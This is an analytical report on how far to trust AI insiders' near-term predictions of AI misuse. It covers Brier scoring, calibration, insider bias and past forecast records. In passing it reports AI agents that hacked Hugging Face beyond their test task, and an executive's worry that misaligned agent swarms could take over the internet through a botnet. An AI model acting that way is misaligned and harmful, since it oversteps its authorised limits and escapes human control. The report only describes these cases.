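# How reliable are insiders' short-term predictions that AI misuse is about to surge?

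## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

People who build or secure AI systems often predict that a serious form of AI misuse is perhaps months or a year or two away. The predictions concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio that imitate real people), elections and fraud. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made one in July 2026. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats.

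Insiders who predict that AI misuse is about to surge probably know things the reader does not. To judge how far to believe them, we need to compare their predictions with events, but it is harder than it looks to establish what the predictions claim and what would count as their coming true.

An insider is someone whose work on AI or its security gives them information the public lacks, such as a laboratory executive, a researcher or a security chief. A short-horizon prediction is one meant to come true within about two years, so Hassabis's 18 months qualifies but "by the late 2030s" does not. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. This excludes accidents and AI agents that break into a network without being told to, although insiders often discuss these alongside misuse. A tipping point is the moment after which a kind of misuse becomes much more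 common, easier or more damaging. This requires much more than a first case. For example, a tipping point in AI-assisted bank fraud would show up in a bank's yearly losses.

### The four stages of misuse

The path from a model in a laboratory to a victim has four stages. Capability means that a model can perform a harmful task. Access means that bad actors can get such a model. Use means that they use it for that task, and harm means that this causes damage that would not have happened otherwise.

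Suppose a town library runs a yearly £100 poetry prize for amateurs and forbids machine-written entries. In January, an executive at an AI company predicts that "within a year, AI cheats will overwhelm contests like this one." By April, the company has a model in its laboratory whose poems the judges cannot tell from the townspeople's, so the capability exists. In September, the company puts the model on sale, which gives cheats access to it. That December, the contest receives 200 entries, and 4 are the model's work, as their senders later admit. This is some use, but too little to overwhelm the contest. None of the four wins, so no honest poet loses the £100 and there is no harm.

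The executive was right about what the model could do, with months to spare, but wrong about the contest. An admirer and a critic could both quote the same sentence and believe the facts supported them.

The words "would not have happened otherwise" matter too, because misuse can rise without adding harm. Suppose a man won the prize last year by copying a poem out of a forgotten anthology, and this year he wins it with the model instead. Misuse has gone up by one case, but the damage is the same because the model gave him no uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have.

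The published framework closest to these stages is Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* (2024). They ask whether a system can serve a given malicious use at all (plausibility), how well it does so (performance) and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). This report groups plausibility and performance under capability. Goldstein and Sastry treat the severity of the harm as part of observed use, and they have no separate stage for access. A study of insiders' predictions needs one, because a claim like Hassabis's is about who will be able to run a model, not what the best model can do.

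Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment that shows how wide the gap between stages can be. Researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that a model could fake public opinion in letters to legislators, but it is no evidence that any lobbyist has tried.

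Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) run into the same confusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 "may both be correct", they write, because they are predicting different things. They also cite a survey that asked AI researchers two similar-sounding questions. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give full automation of labor the same chance until 2116, 69 years later.

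Nobody knows how long harm usually takes to follow a new AI capability. According to Sarma and colleagues, the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. If harm trails capability by three years, an insider who correctly foresees a capability and predicts harm within a year will always be wrong about the harm.

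Engineers have also had to deal with vague language. In a seminar transcribed in Tetlock (2015), *Edge Master Class 2015*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described an example to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. Brooks said that people at NASA used to describe the maturity of a technology in very fuzzy terms, until the agency introduced a ladder of explicit levels, from a laboratory demonstration to a flight on a mission. He thought that these few labels had changed how people thought.

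### What a prediction needs before anyone can score it

A scoreable prediction has an event, a threshold, a deadline, a probability and a source needed for its resolution. Resolution means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether the prediction came true.

Forecasting platforms have learned most of this from disputes. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for defined terms, explicit dates, authoritative sources, rules for edge cases and a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also include a test, which they credit to Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant could say definitely that the event had or had not happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because countries now rarely declare war and conduct "special military operations" instead. When a big question fails, Metaculus advises breaking it into several narrow ones.

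Even ordinary words can make a prediction ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that whether Waymo, the driverless-car company, will "expand to London" has no single answer, because expanding could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, stages that arrive months apart. A deadline does not make a vague event precise. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. Both bettors were careful, but they still needed an arbiter because they had not settled what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

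Some predictions have deadlines too vague to miss. In October 2026, Hassabis warned a summit in Dublin that matters could turn critical as early as next year or in the next few years, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian relay of a Reuters report. If nothing happens in 2027, the prediction still won't have failed, because it also covers the next few years.

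Now take an invented warning, "AI-enabled attacks will soon explode". (It is barely invented: SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) put those last words over an open letter whose own phrase, in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, was "far more widespread and sophisticated".) A version that someone could resolve might read:

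> Will the national cyber agency's annual report for 2027 list at least 300 hospital break-ins in which its investigators found that the attackers had used an AI model? The report for 2026 listed 100. If the agency has not published the 2027 report by 30 June 2028, the question is void. Probability: 35%.

The example is invented, including the agency, but it has all five parts. The event is a break-in at a hospital with AI involved, the threshold is 300, the deadline is the end of 2027, the probability is 35%, and the outcome is judged by the agency's report. It still needs rules for whether to count an attacker who used a chatbot only to fix the spelling in an email, and for what happens if the count rises only because the agency hires more investigators and finds more cases.

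Rewriting the prediction also adds details that the speaker didn't give. The new version takes "explode" to mean that the count triples, so a rise from 100 to 180 makes the prediction fail, though a reader who took "explode" to mean a 50% rise would call it a success. The new version also measures the use stage, while the speaker may have meant harm, which would require counting something like cancelled operations. Anyone who scores old predictions makes choices like these and should state them.

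### Base rates, the Brier score and calibration

A prediction stated as a probability can be compared with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened, or predictions of the same kind have come true, in the past. If a region's hospitals suffered a week-long shutdown in 2 of the last 10 years, someone who knows nothing else should start at about 20% for next year. If 5 of 20 similar earlier warnings came true on time, another starting point is 25%. An insider's prediction adds something only if it is more accurate than these base rates.

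The usual measure of "better" is the Brier score, after Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by shading their forecasts. In its modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts:

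Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% probability to an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who gives it 30% scores 0.09. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.49 respectively. Someone who gives every event 50% always scores 0.25.

Brier's example used ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. A forecaster who can't tell rainy days from dry ones does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21. The forecaster in the example scored about 0.095, less than half of that, and the difference measures skill. Both scores are halved to match the modern form, because Brier counted the rain and no-rain columns separately, giving a scale from 0 to 2.

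Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, she can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 90% to get attention, she can expect 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. The penalty for small exaggerations is slight, though. In the seminar with Tetlock, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that a person who says 100% and turns out right becomes the one everybody consults, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that someone who believes 95% might do best to say 100%. That exaggeration would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, which would hardly deter such a forecaster. The score also barely separates forecasts of rare events. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who always says 2% can expect 0.0196 and one who always says "never" can expect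 0.02. This is a weakness when predicting catastrophes, because it is dangerous to listen to the second forecaster.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier also checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasters were badly overconfident about rain, but their forecasts were still informative, because it rained more often when they gave rain a higher chance. Brier recommended that they adjust their scale. A reader can make that adjustment for them, and for an overconfident insider too if the insider has a track record to base it on.

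Insiders mostly have no track record of predicting AI misuse. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes roughly 100 separate questions to tell reliably who forecasts well. Few if any executives seem to have made that many dated predictions about misuse, let alone attached probabilities to them. Sarma and colleagues say the calibration of experts on AGI is similarly difficult to judge because they have no track record on that question.

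### Hit, late or miss

Most public warnings from insiders give at most a date, without a probability. Suppose an executive says that an attack will come "within a year", and it does not. Her Brier score is 0.90 if she meant a 95% chance, 0.36 if she meant 60%, and 0.04 if she meant 20%. Her statement could mean any of the three, so we can't score it. "Could", the word Hassabis used in July, is even vaguer because it fits any probability above zero.

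Meteorologists have been scoring forecasts the longest. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists separate methods for probability forecasts and for forecasts expressed in words, which can be sorted into categories or inspected by eye. This report sorts insiders' warnings into categories too. A prediction is a hit if the event came by the deadline, late if it came afterwards, and a miss if it had not come by December 2026. The report does not score predictions whose deadlines are still ahead, such as Hassabis's 18-month prediction, which runs until January 2028.

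A prediction is marked on its date, its stage and its direction. The verdict applies to the stage the speaker named. If the wording leaves the stage open, each stage gets its own mark. The mark for direction depends on whether the thing moved the way the speaker said, however far it moved. This is an easy test to pass, and it may be the only one that can be applied to a warning like "attacks will soon explode".

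The poetry prize shows how the marks work. Suppose that in the second year the model wrote 90 of the 240 entries. The library is alarmed and makes each finalist compose a verse on the spot, and the cheats then withdraw.

| Stage | After one year | After two years | Direction | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Judges cannot tell the model's poems apart | Same | As predicted | Hit |
| Access | Model on sale since September | Same | As predicted | Hit |
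| Use | 4 of 200 entries | 90 of 240 entries | As predicted | Late |
| Harm | No honest entrant lost the prize | Same | No change | Miss |

The executive predicted that cheats would overwhelm contests, which is a claim about use, so the verdict is "late". After one year the verdict would have been "miss". Any miss can still become "late" with more time, so recent misses should be treated with caution. The miss at the harm stage also needs caution, because the library acted on the danger and a warning can help prevent the predicted harm.

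The 4 in the table also counts only people who admitted it. Goldstein and Sastry expect many malicious uses of AI to go undetected, and they add that if the hidden cases differ systematically from the known ones, the known ones give a biased picture. A miss at the use stage therefore means that nobody has found the event, which is weaker evidence that nothing happened when the event is a secret crime than when it is rain.

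## What insiders know and what may bias them

An insider's prediction reaches the public after the insider learns something in private, judges what it means for the future and decides to speak, and a reporter chooses to quote them. Each of these steps can make the published prediction more or less accurate.

### Private information

Staff at AI labs use new models before anyone else does. In April 2026, for example, most outsiders could not try Claude Mythos Preview because its developer, Anthropic, judged it so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations. Staff also see test results that their company may never publish and reports on customers who abuse the models already on sale.

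Seeing a trend early can help insiders make good forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave an example in March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, when he worked at OpenAI, he and some colleagues noticed that models got steadily better at all kinds of tasks when given more computation and data. They saw this in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold for models costing billions. They expected that within five years AI would be helping people write code and earning billions of dollars, and it has done both. But this is Amodei's own account, and people tend to remember their successful forecasts.

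Internal tests also miss some capabilities. Amodei told the same audience that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. He hoped that if criminals were going to do something terrible with "model six", early signs would appear in model five.

A company would look for those signs in its abuse reports, but these cover only its own customers. A criminal who runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) never appears in them. If a company bans 10 fraudsters in January and 50 in June, fraud may be surging, or the company may have five times as many customers. Its investigators also see only the fraudsters who use its model, so they may overestimate how much of all fraud involves AI.

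### How well insiders judge

Finance allows a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders, because a company's managers and outside analysts often forecast the same earnings, which the company later reports. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on what they decided to do next, for instance when the company had unusually large inventories, idle capacity or a loss. Analysts were more accurate when the company's fortunes followed broader economic factors, such as GDP or energy costs. The study found no advantage for either group when earnings moved with the rest of the industry.

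If the same holds for AI, laboratory executives should be better than outsiders at predicting capability and access, meaning what their own next model will do and when they will release it. They should have much less of an advantage in predicting use and harm, which depend on criminals, banks and the police. Hassabis's warning about open-source models is mostly about what other companies will release, so it resembles the industry-level forecasts on which managers did no better than analysts. Predicting earnings is very different from predicting cyberattacks, so I would treat this as a reasonable starting guess.

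There is some evidence that insiders' advantage grows in turbulent times. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) describes research in which managers' forecasts became relatively more accurate during downturns. The researchers think this happens because managers can better infer how a downturn will affect their own company.

People who know more can still misjudge how much they know. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, used quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011 that asked executives, mostly the finance chiefs of American companies, to predict the stock market's return over the next year. Each executive gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If those estimates had been accurate, the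 return would have landed between the two figures about 80% of the time. It did so in 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

The finance chiefs' ranges were far too narrow. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while one covering the middle 80% of past yearly returns would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range wider than that. They did worst when the market was most uncertain, and even in the calmest quarters the return fell inside their ranges only 59% of the time.

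Finance chiefs have no inside information about the whole stock market, so this study measures their overconfidence and provides little evidence about the value of private knowledge. But those who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited to each survey answered, and those who didn't may have been more careful.

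A follow-up study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* by Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues, suggests that feedback helps. It tracked finance chiefs who had made several market forecasts. On average, the finance chiefs were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, and after the market landed outside someone's range, that person's next range was considerably wider. An AI executive who only ever says that attacks "could" soon surge never gets this correction, because no outcome would prove the forecast wrong.

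The planning fallacy may also bias insiders. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this name to people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. A family expects a new kitchen in six weeks because they picture the builders arriving and fitting the cupboards, without asking how long their neighbors' kitchens took. An executive who predicts what AI will do next year is partly predicting the company's own project, so the predicted date is likely to be too early. The fallacy applies less directly to what criminals will do, but someone who imagines each step of an attack going well can make much the same mistake.

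### The prediction about 90% of code

At the same event in March 2025, Amodei made a short-term prediction about programming rather than misuse. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. This prediction is unusually easy to check, and Amodei was in an excellent position to know what was happening at his own company.

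The six months ended in September 2025. That month, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In a later interview, he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

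Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disagreed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that the answer depends on which code counts, and gives rough estimates for a little over seven months after the prediction:

| What counts as code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, on a minority of teams | About 90% |
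| Code merged into the shared codebase, across Anthropic | About 50% |
| Everything useful, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |

Redwood thinks most people would understand "written" in the second sense, and on that reading the prediction missed its deadline. The prediction was further off if Amodei meant all professional programmers, as his words suggest. These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so Redwood, an outsider, needed inside information to correct Amodei.

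Amodei did not say how likely he thought the 90% figure was, but Redwood Research supposes that he meant about a 65% chance within six months. On that assumption, his Brier score would be 0.65² = 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have gotten by saying 50%.

Redwood instead expected Anthropic to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That is still true in December, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%. For Anthropic, the prediction was wrong at its deadline but may have come true since. Amodei was right about the direction, and the change he foresaw came quickly, though not within six months.

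Even a correct prediction would have meant less than it seemed to. Redwood Research guesses that engineers get less than twice as much done when AI writes 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. Figures on misuse can mislead in the same way, because misuse can rise without adding harm.

### The prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made a much bolder prediction in the same month, in recommendations to the White House. It expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, and gave no probability. Amodei was more cautious at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said such systems would arrive in two, three or maybe four years (between March 2027 and March 2029), and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

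In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's official prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. It proposed testing the prediction by whether AI can do nearly all of the work of AI research, nearly all the scientific work that a typical laboratory could do remotely, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from home. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

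Redwood then worked backwards to the steps required along the way. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day. By June it would manage two-week tasks, by September tasks that take many months, and by December it would do nearly all research engineering by itself. Redwood doubted this timeline because of a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On that trend, the length would reach only about 16 hours by the end of 2026.

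Progress has been faster than Redwood's trend. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. But 27 hours is less than a working week, and Redwood's schedule had them reaching many months by September, so Anthropic's prediction still looks too early.

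The prediction remains open, and parts of it have come true, since AI now proves mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In November, he proposed speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to prevent "full" self-improvement of this kind, which suggests he didn't think it had happened yet.

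### Why insiders speak, and the calls for a slowdown

A warning can benefit the person who gives it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that it advertises the product, because people will assume that an AI that could wipe out civilization can also handle routine work such as email. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that it also attracts investors, because a technology that could end the human race sounds worth a huge share of society's money. A warning can also lead to regulation that hurts the speaker's competitors, and a security company that warns about attacks is usually selling protection against them.

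But warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Customers may avoid a model that its own maker calls dangerous, and governments may restrict it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

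These motives became a public argument in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were the acceleration since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to complete a test (ABC News, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). He wanted every leading laboratory to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

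Within hours, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to let evaluators in too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Critics noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Serazio thinks the risks can be real and that the warnings help sell the shares anyway, whether or not anyone intends it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei means what he says, but points out that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees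 around them, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), arguing that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in technology.

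I find this convincing evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell AI. It is much less useful for judging whether their dates are right. A professor who gives extinction a 10% chance hasn't predicted what will happen by next September, and someone can have worried sincerely since 2013 and still be wrong about 2027. The agreement between current and former employees is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who worked together have often learned from the same tests and colleagues.

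Sincere people can also be badly overconfident. The finance chiefs could answer their survey anonymously, so they had little to gain from impressing anyone, but the market landed outside their ranges 64% of the time. Even if we could prove that Amodei believed every word of his essay, we would still need to know how well he predicts this sort of thing.

Companies' actions can tell us more about their sincerity than their statements, particularly when the actions go against their commercial interests. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but this is a fairly small sacrifice for a company that already tests its models heavily. Delaying the sale of shares would have been stronger evidence. Berkowitz mentions two steps that involve greater sacrifices. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity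 concerns, and Anthropic's policy chief asked for a law that could block unsafe models, presumably including Anthropic's own.

Insiders can also have motives to reassure people. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against a slowdown that same week, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). His advice was to "run as fast as you can". A reader who discounts Amodei's warning because Anthropic might profit from it should discount Huang's advice for the same reason.

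### What reaches the public

Reporters publish only a few of the predictions they hear. Suppose a reporter asks 20 security chiefs about AI-assisted break-ins next year. Nineteen expect a rise of between 10% and 50%, and one expects ten times as many break-ins. The reporter will probably quote the last one. All 20 may have answered honestly, but readers see a prediction that 19 of them would reject. Quoting prominent experts does not solve this, since Tetlock found that they tended to forecast less accurately than obscure ones.

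Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when worries about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through social media. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to its likelihood.

News articles also leave insiders' qualifications out of their headlines and openings. In his September essay, Amodei considered a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable. His "worry" was that a swarm like that "could be capable" of seizing control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Berkowitz's article quotes the sentence in full, but it opens with a warning of "potentially devastating consequences in a matter of months" and says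 that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

The essay predicts a capability, within a window that runs to September 2027, though someone who reads only the opening will expect a disaster by March 2027. An undamaged internet in September 2027 would therefore not prove Amodei wrong. The prediction also isn't about misuse in this report's sense, because it concerns agents that attack without anyone telling them to.

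Follow-up questions can bring out qualifications that headlines omit. When Benioff asked Amodei whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said "on many teams", but many journalists reported only his first answer. Redwood Research puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that come with its models, because the company has more ways of catching errors in them. Redwood suggested that Anthropic publish the share of code written by AI in a system card and explain exactly how it measured that share.

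## The record of earlier technology forecasts and misuse warnings

Insiders have made too few AI misuse predictions with specific dates to have a track record, so we have to estimate their reliability from how often similar predictions came true. These are forecasts of new technologies and warnings that someone would soon misuse an existing one.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts received an average rating of "Okay" or better. Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers and satellite television, but wrong about human hibernation and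 mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener got 45% right over 33 years, but they seem to have expected much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they thought 90–95% of the innovations would arrive on time, though he admits their wording is ambiguous. If they had given every item a 92.5% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as giving every item a 50% chance.

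About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suspected this was because computing already had steady trends in cost and performance in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to mark each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

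Kott and Perconti used a generous scoring rule, which counted a technology if any country had a prototype that passed its tests, if a company sold it, or if a military was trying it out. Their figure of 76% rises to 81% if every forecast marked at least half true is a success, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising line of research. Fye and colleagues, who required the date to be roughly right, found a success rate of only 14% for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

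They deliberately ignored whether anyone had used the technology in a war, because that depends on politics. Their 76% therefore measures only how often forecasts of capability were right, and predictions about later stages, such as use, are probably less accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked American predictions from that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in the field did no better than anyone else.

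These hit rates also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, so forecasters could have a perfect hit rate and still fail to warn an army about a weapon that defeats it. Kott and Perconti regard this omission as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. They reduced each one to a single date, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. About a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Few forecasters would have to answer for a miss that many years later. By 2012, 15 of the predicted dates had passed, and all 15 predictions had failed.

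All 15 predictions were about the same event, the arrival of human-level AI. Once it had failed to appear by 2012, every earlier date had to be wrong, so the hit rate of 0 out of 15 is closer to one failure than to fifteen separate ones.

The study's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They had misread a column recording how people arrived at their predictions as one recording who was an expert. As a result, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by profession. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The people working on AGI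 tended to expect it sooner, but this doesn't show whose predictions were more accurate.

Published predictions may also be bolder than most researchers' own expectations. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early-1970s poll of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. None expected human-level AI within five years, and only 1% chose ten years.

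### Promises for next year

Insiders who warn about AI misuse usually mean the next year or two. The best-known predictions on that timescale are about driverless cars. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In October 2016, he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he said he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. In July 2020, he said he was confident that the basic functions of a fully autonomous car would be ready that year.

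All four promises missed their deadlines. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and Tesla started a small one in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk was right about where the technology was heading, and he knew more about Tesla's software than almost anyone outside the company. But a car that handles 99% of situations still needs human supervision, so the work looked nearly finished for years.

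The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors at the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, offers a broader sample of forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the investors grade themselves a year later. They have graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

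The investors publish a reason for each verdict and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. If all 13 partial hits were counted as misses, the hit rate would stay at 48%, and if all were counted as hits, it would be 67%. In the latest batch, 5 of the 10 verdicts were partial. One of those predictions was that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 elections. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the investors graded it before the November vote, when data centers were already a campaign issue but nobody knew whether they would affect the results.

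Most of the missed forecasts were too early. In 2018, the investors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would explicitly become part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. In an analysis of their forecasts up to 2024, they scored best on what AI companies would build and sell (75%, counting partial hits as half) and only 38% each on geopolitics and on investment, their own profession. Those two categories had only four forecasts each.

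How much skill a 48% hit rate shows depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. The investors point out that they choose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular merger. A 48% hit rate is excellent if an informed person would have given each event a 20% chance, but poor if they would have given it 70%. The investors didn't publish probabilities and nobody else forecast the same list, so we can't tell which is closer.

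### Warnings about weapons of mass destruction

The largest set of scoreable misuse warnings comes from a survey by the US senator Richard Lugar. In late 2004 and early 2005, he sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world:

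| Attack | Within 5 years: average (median) | Within 10 years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

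None of these attacks happened within ten years, or even by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024). The Syrian government carried out a large chemical attack on civilians near Damascus in August 2013, but the question was about attacks by terrorists.
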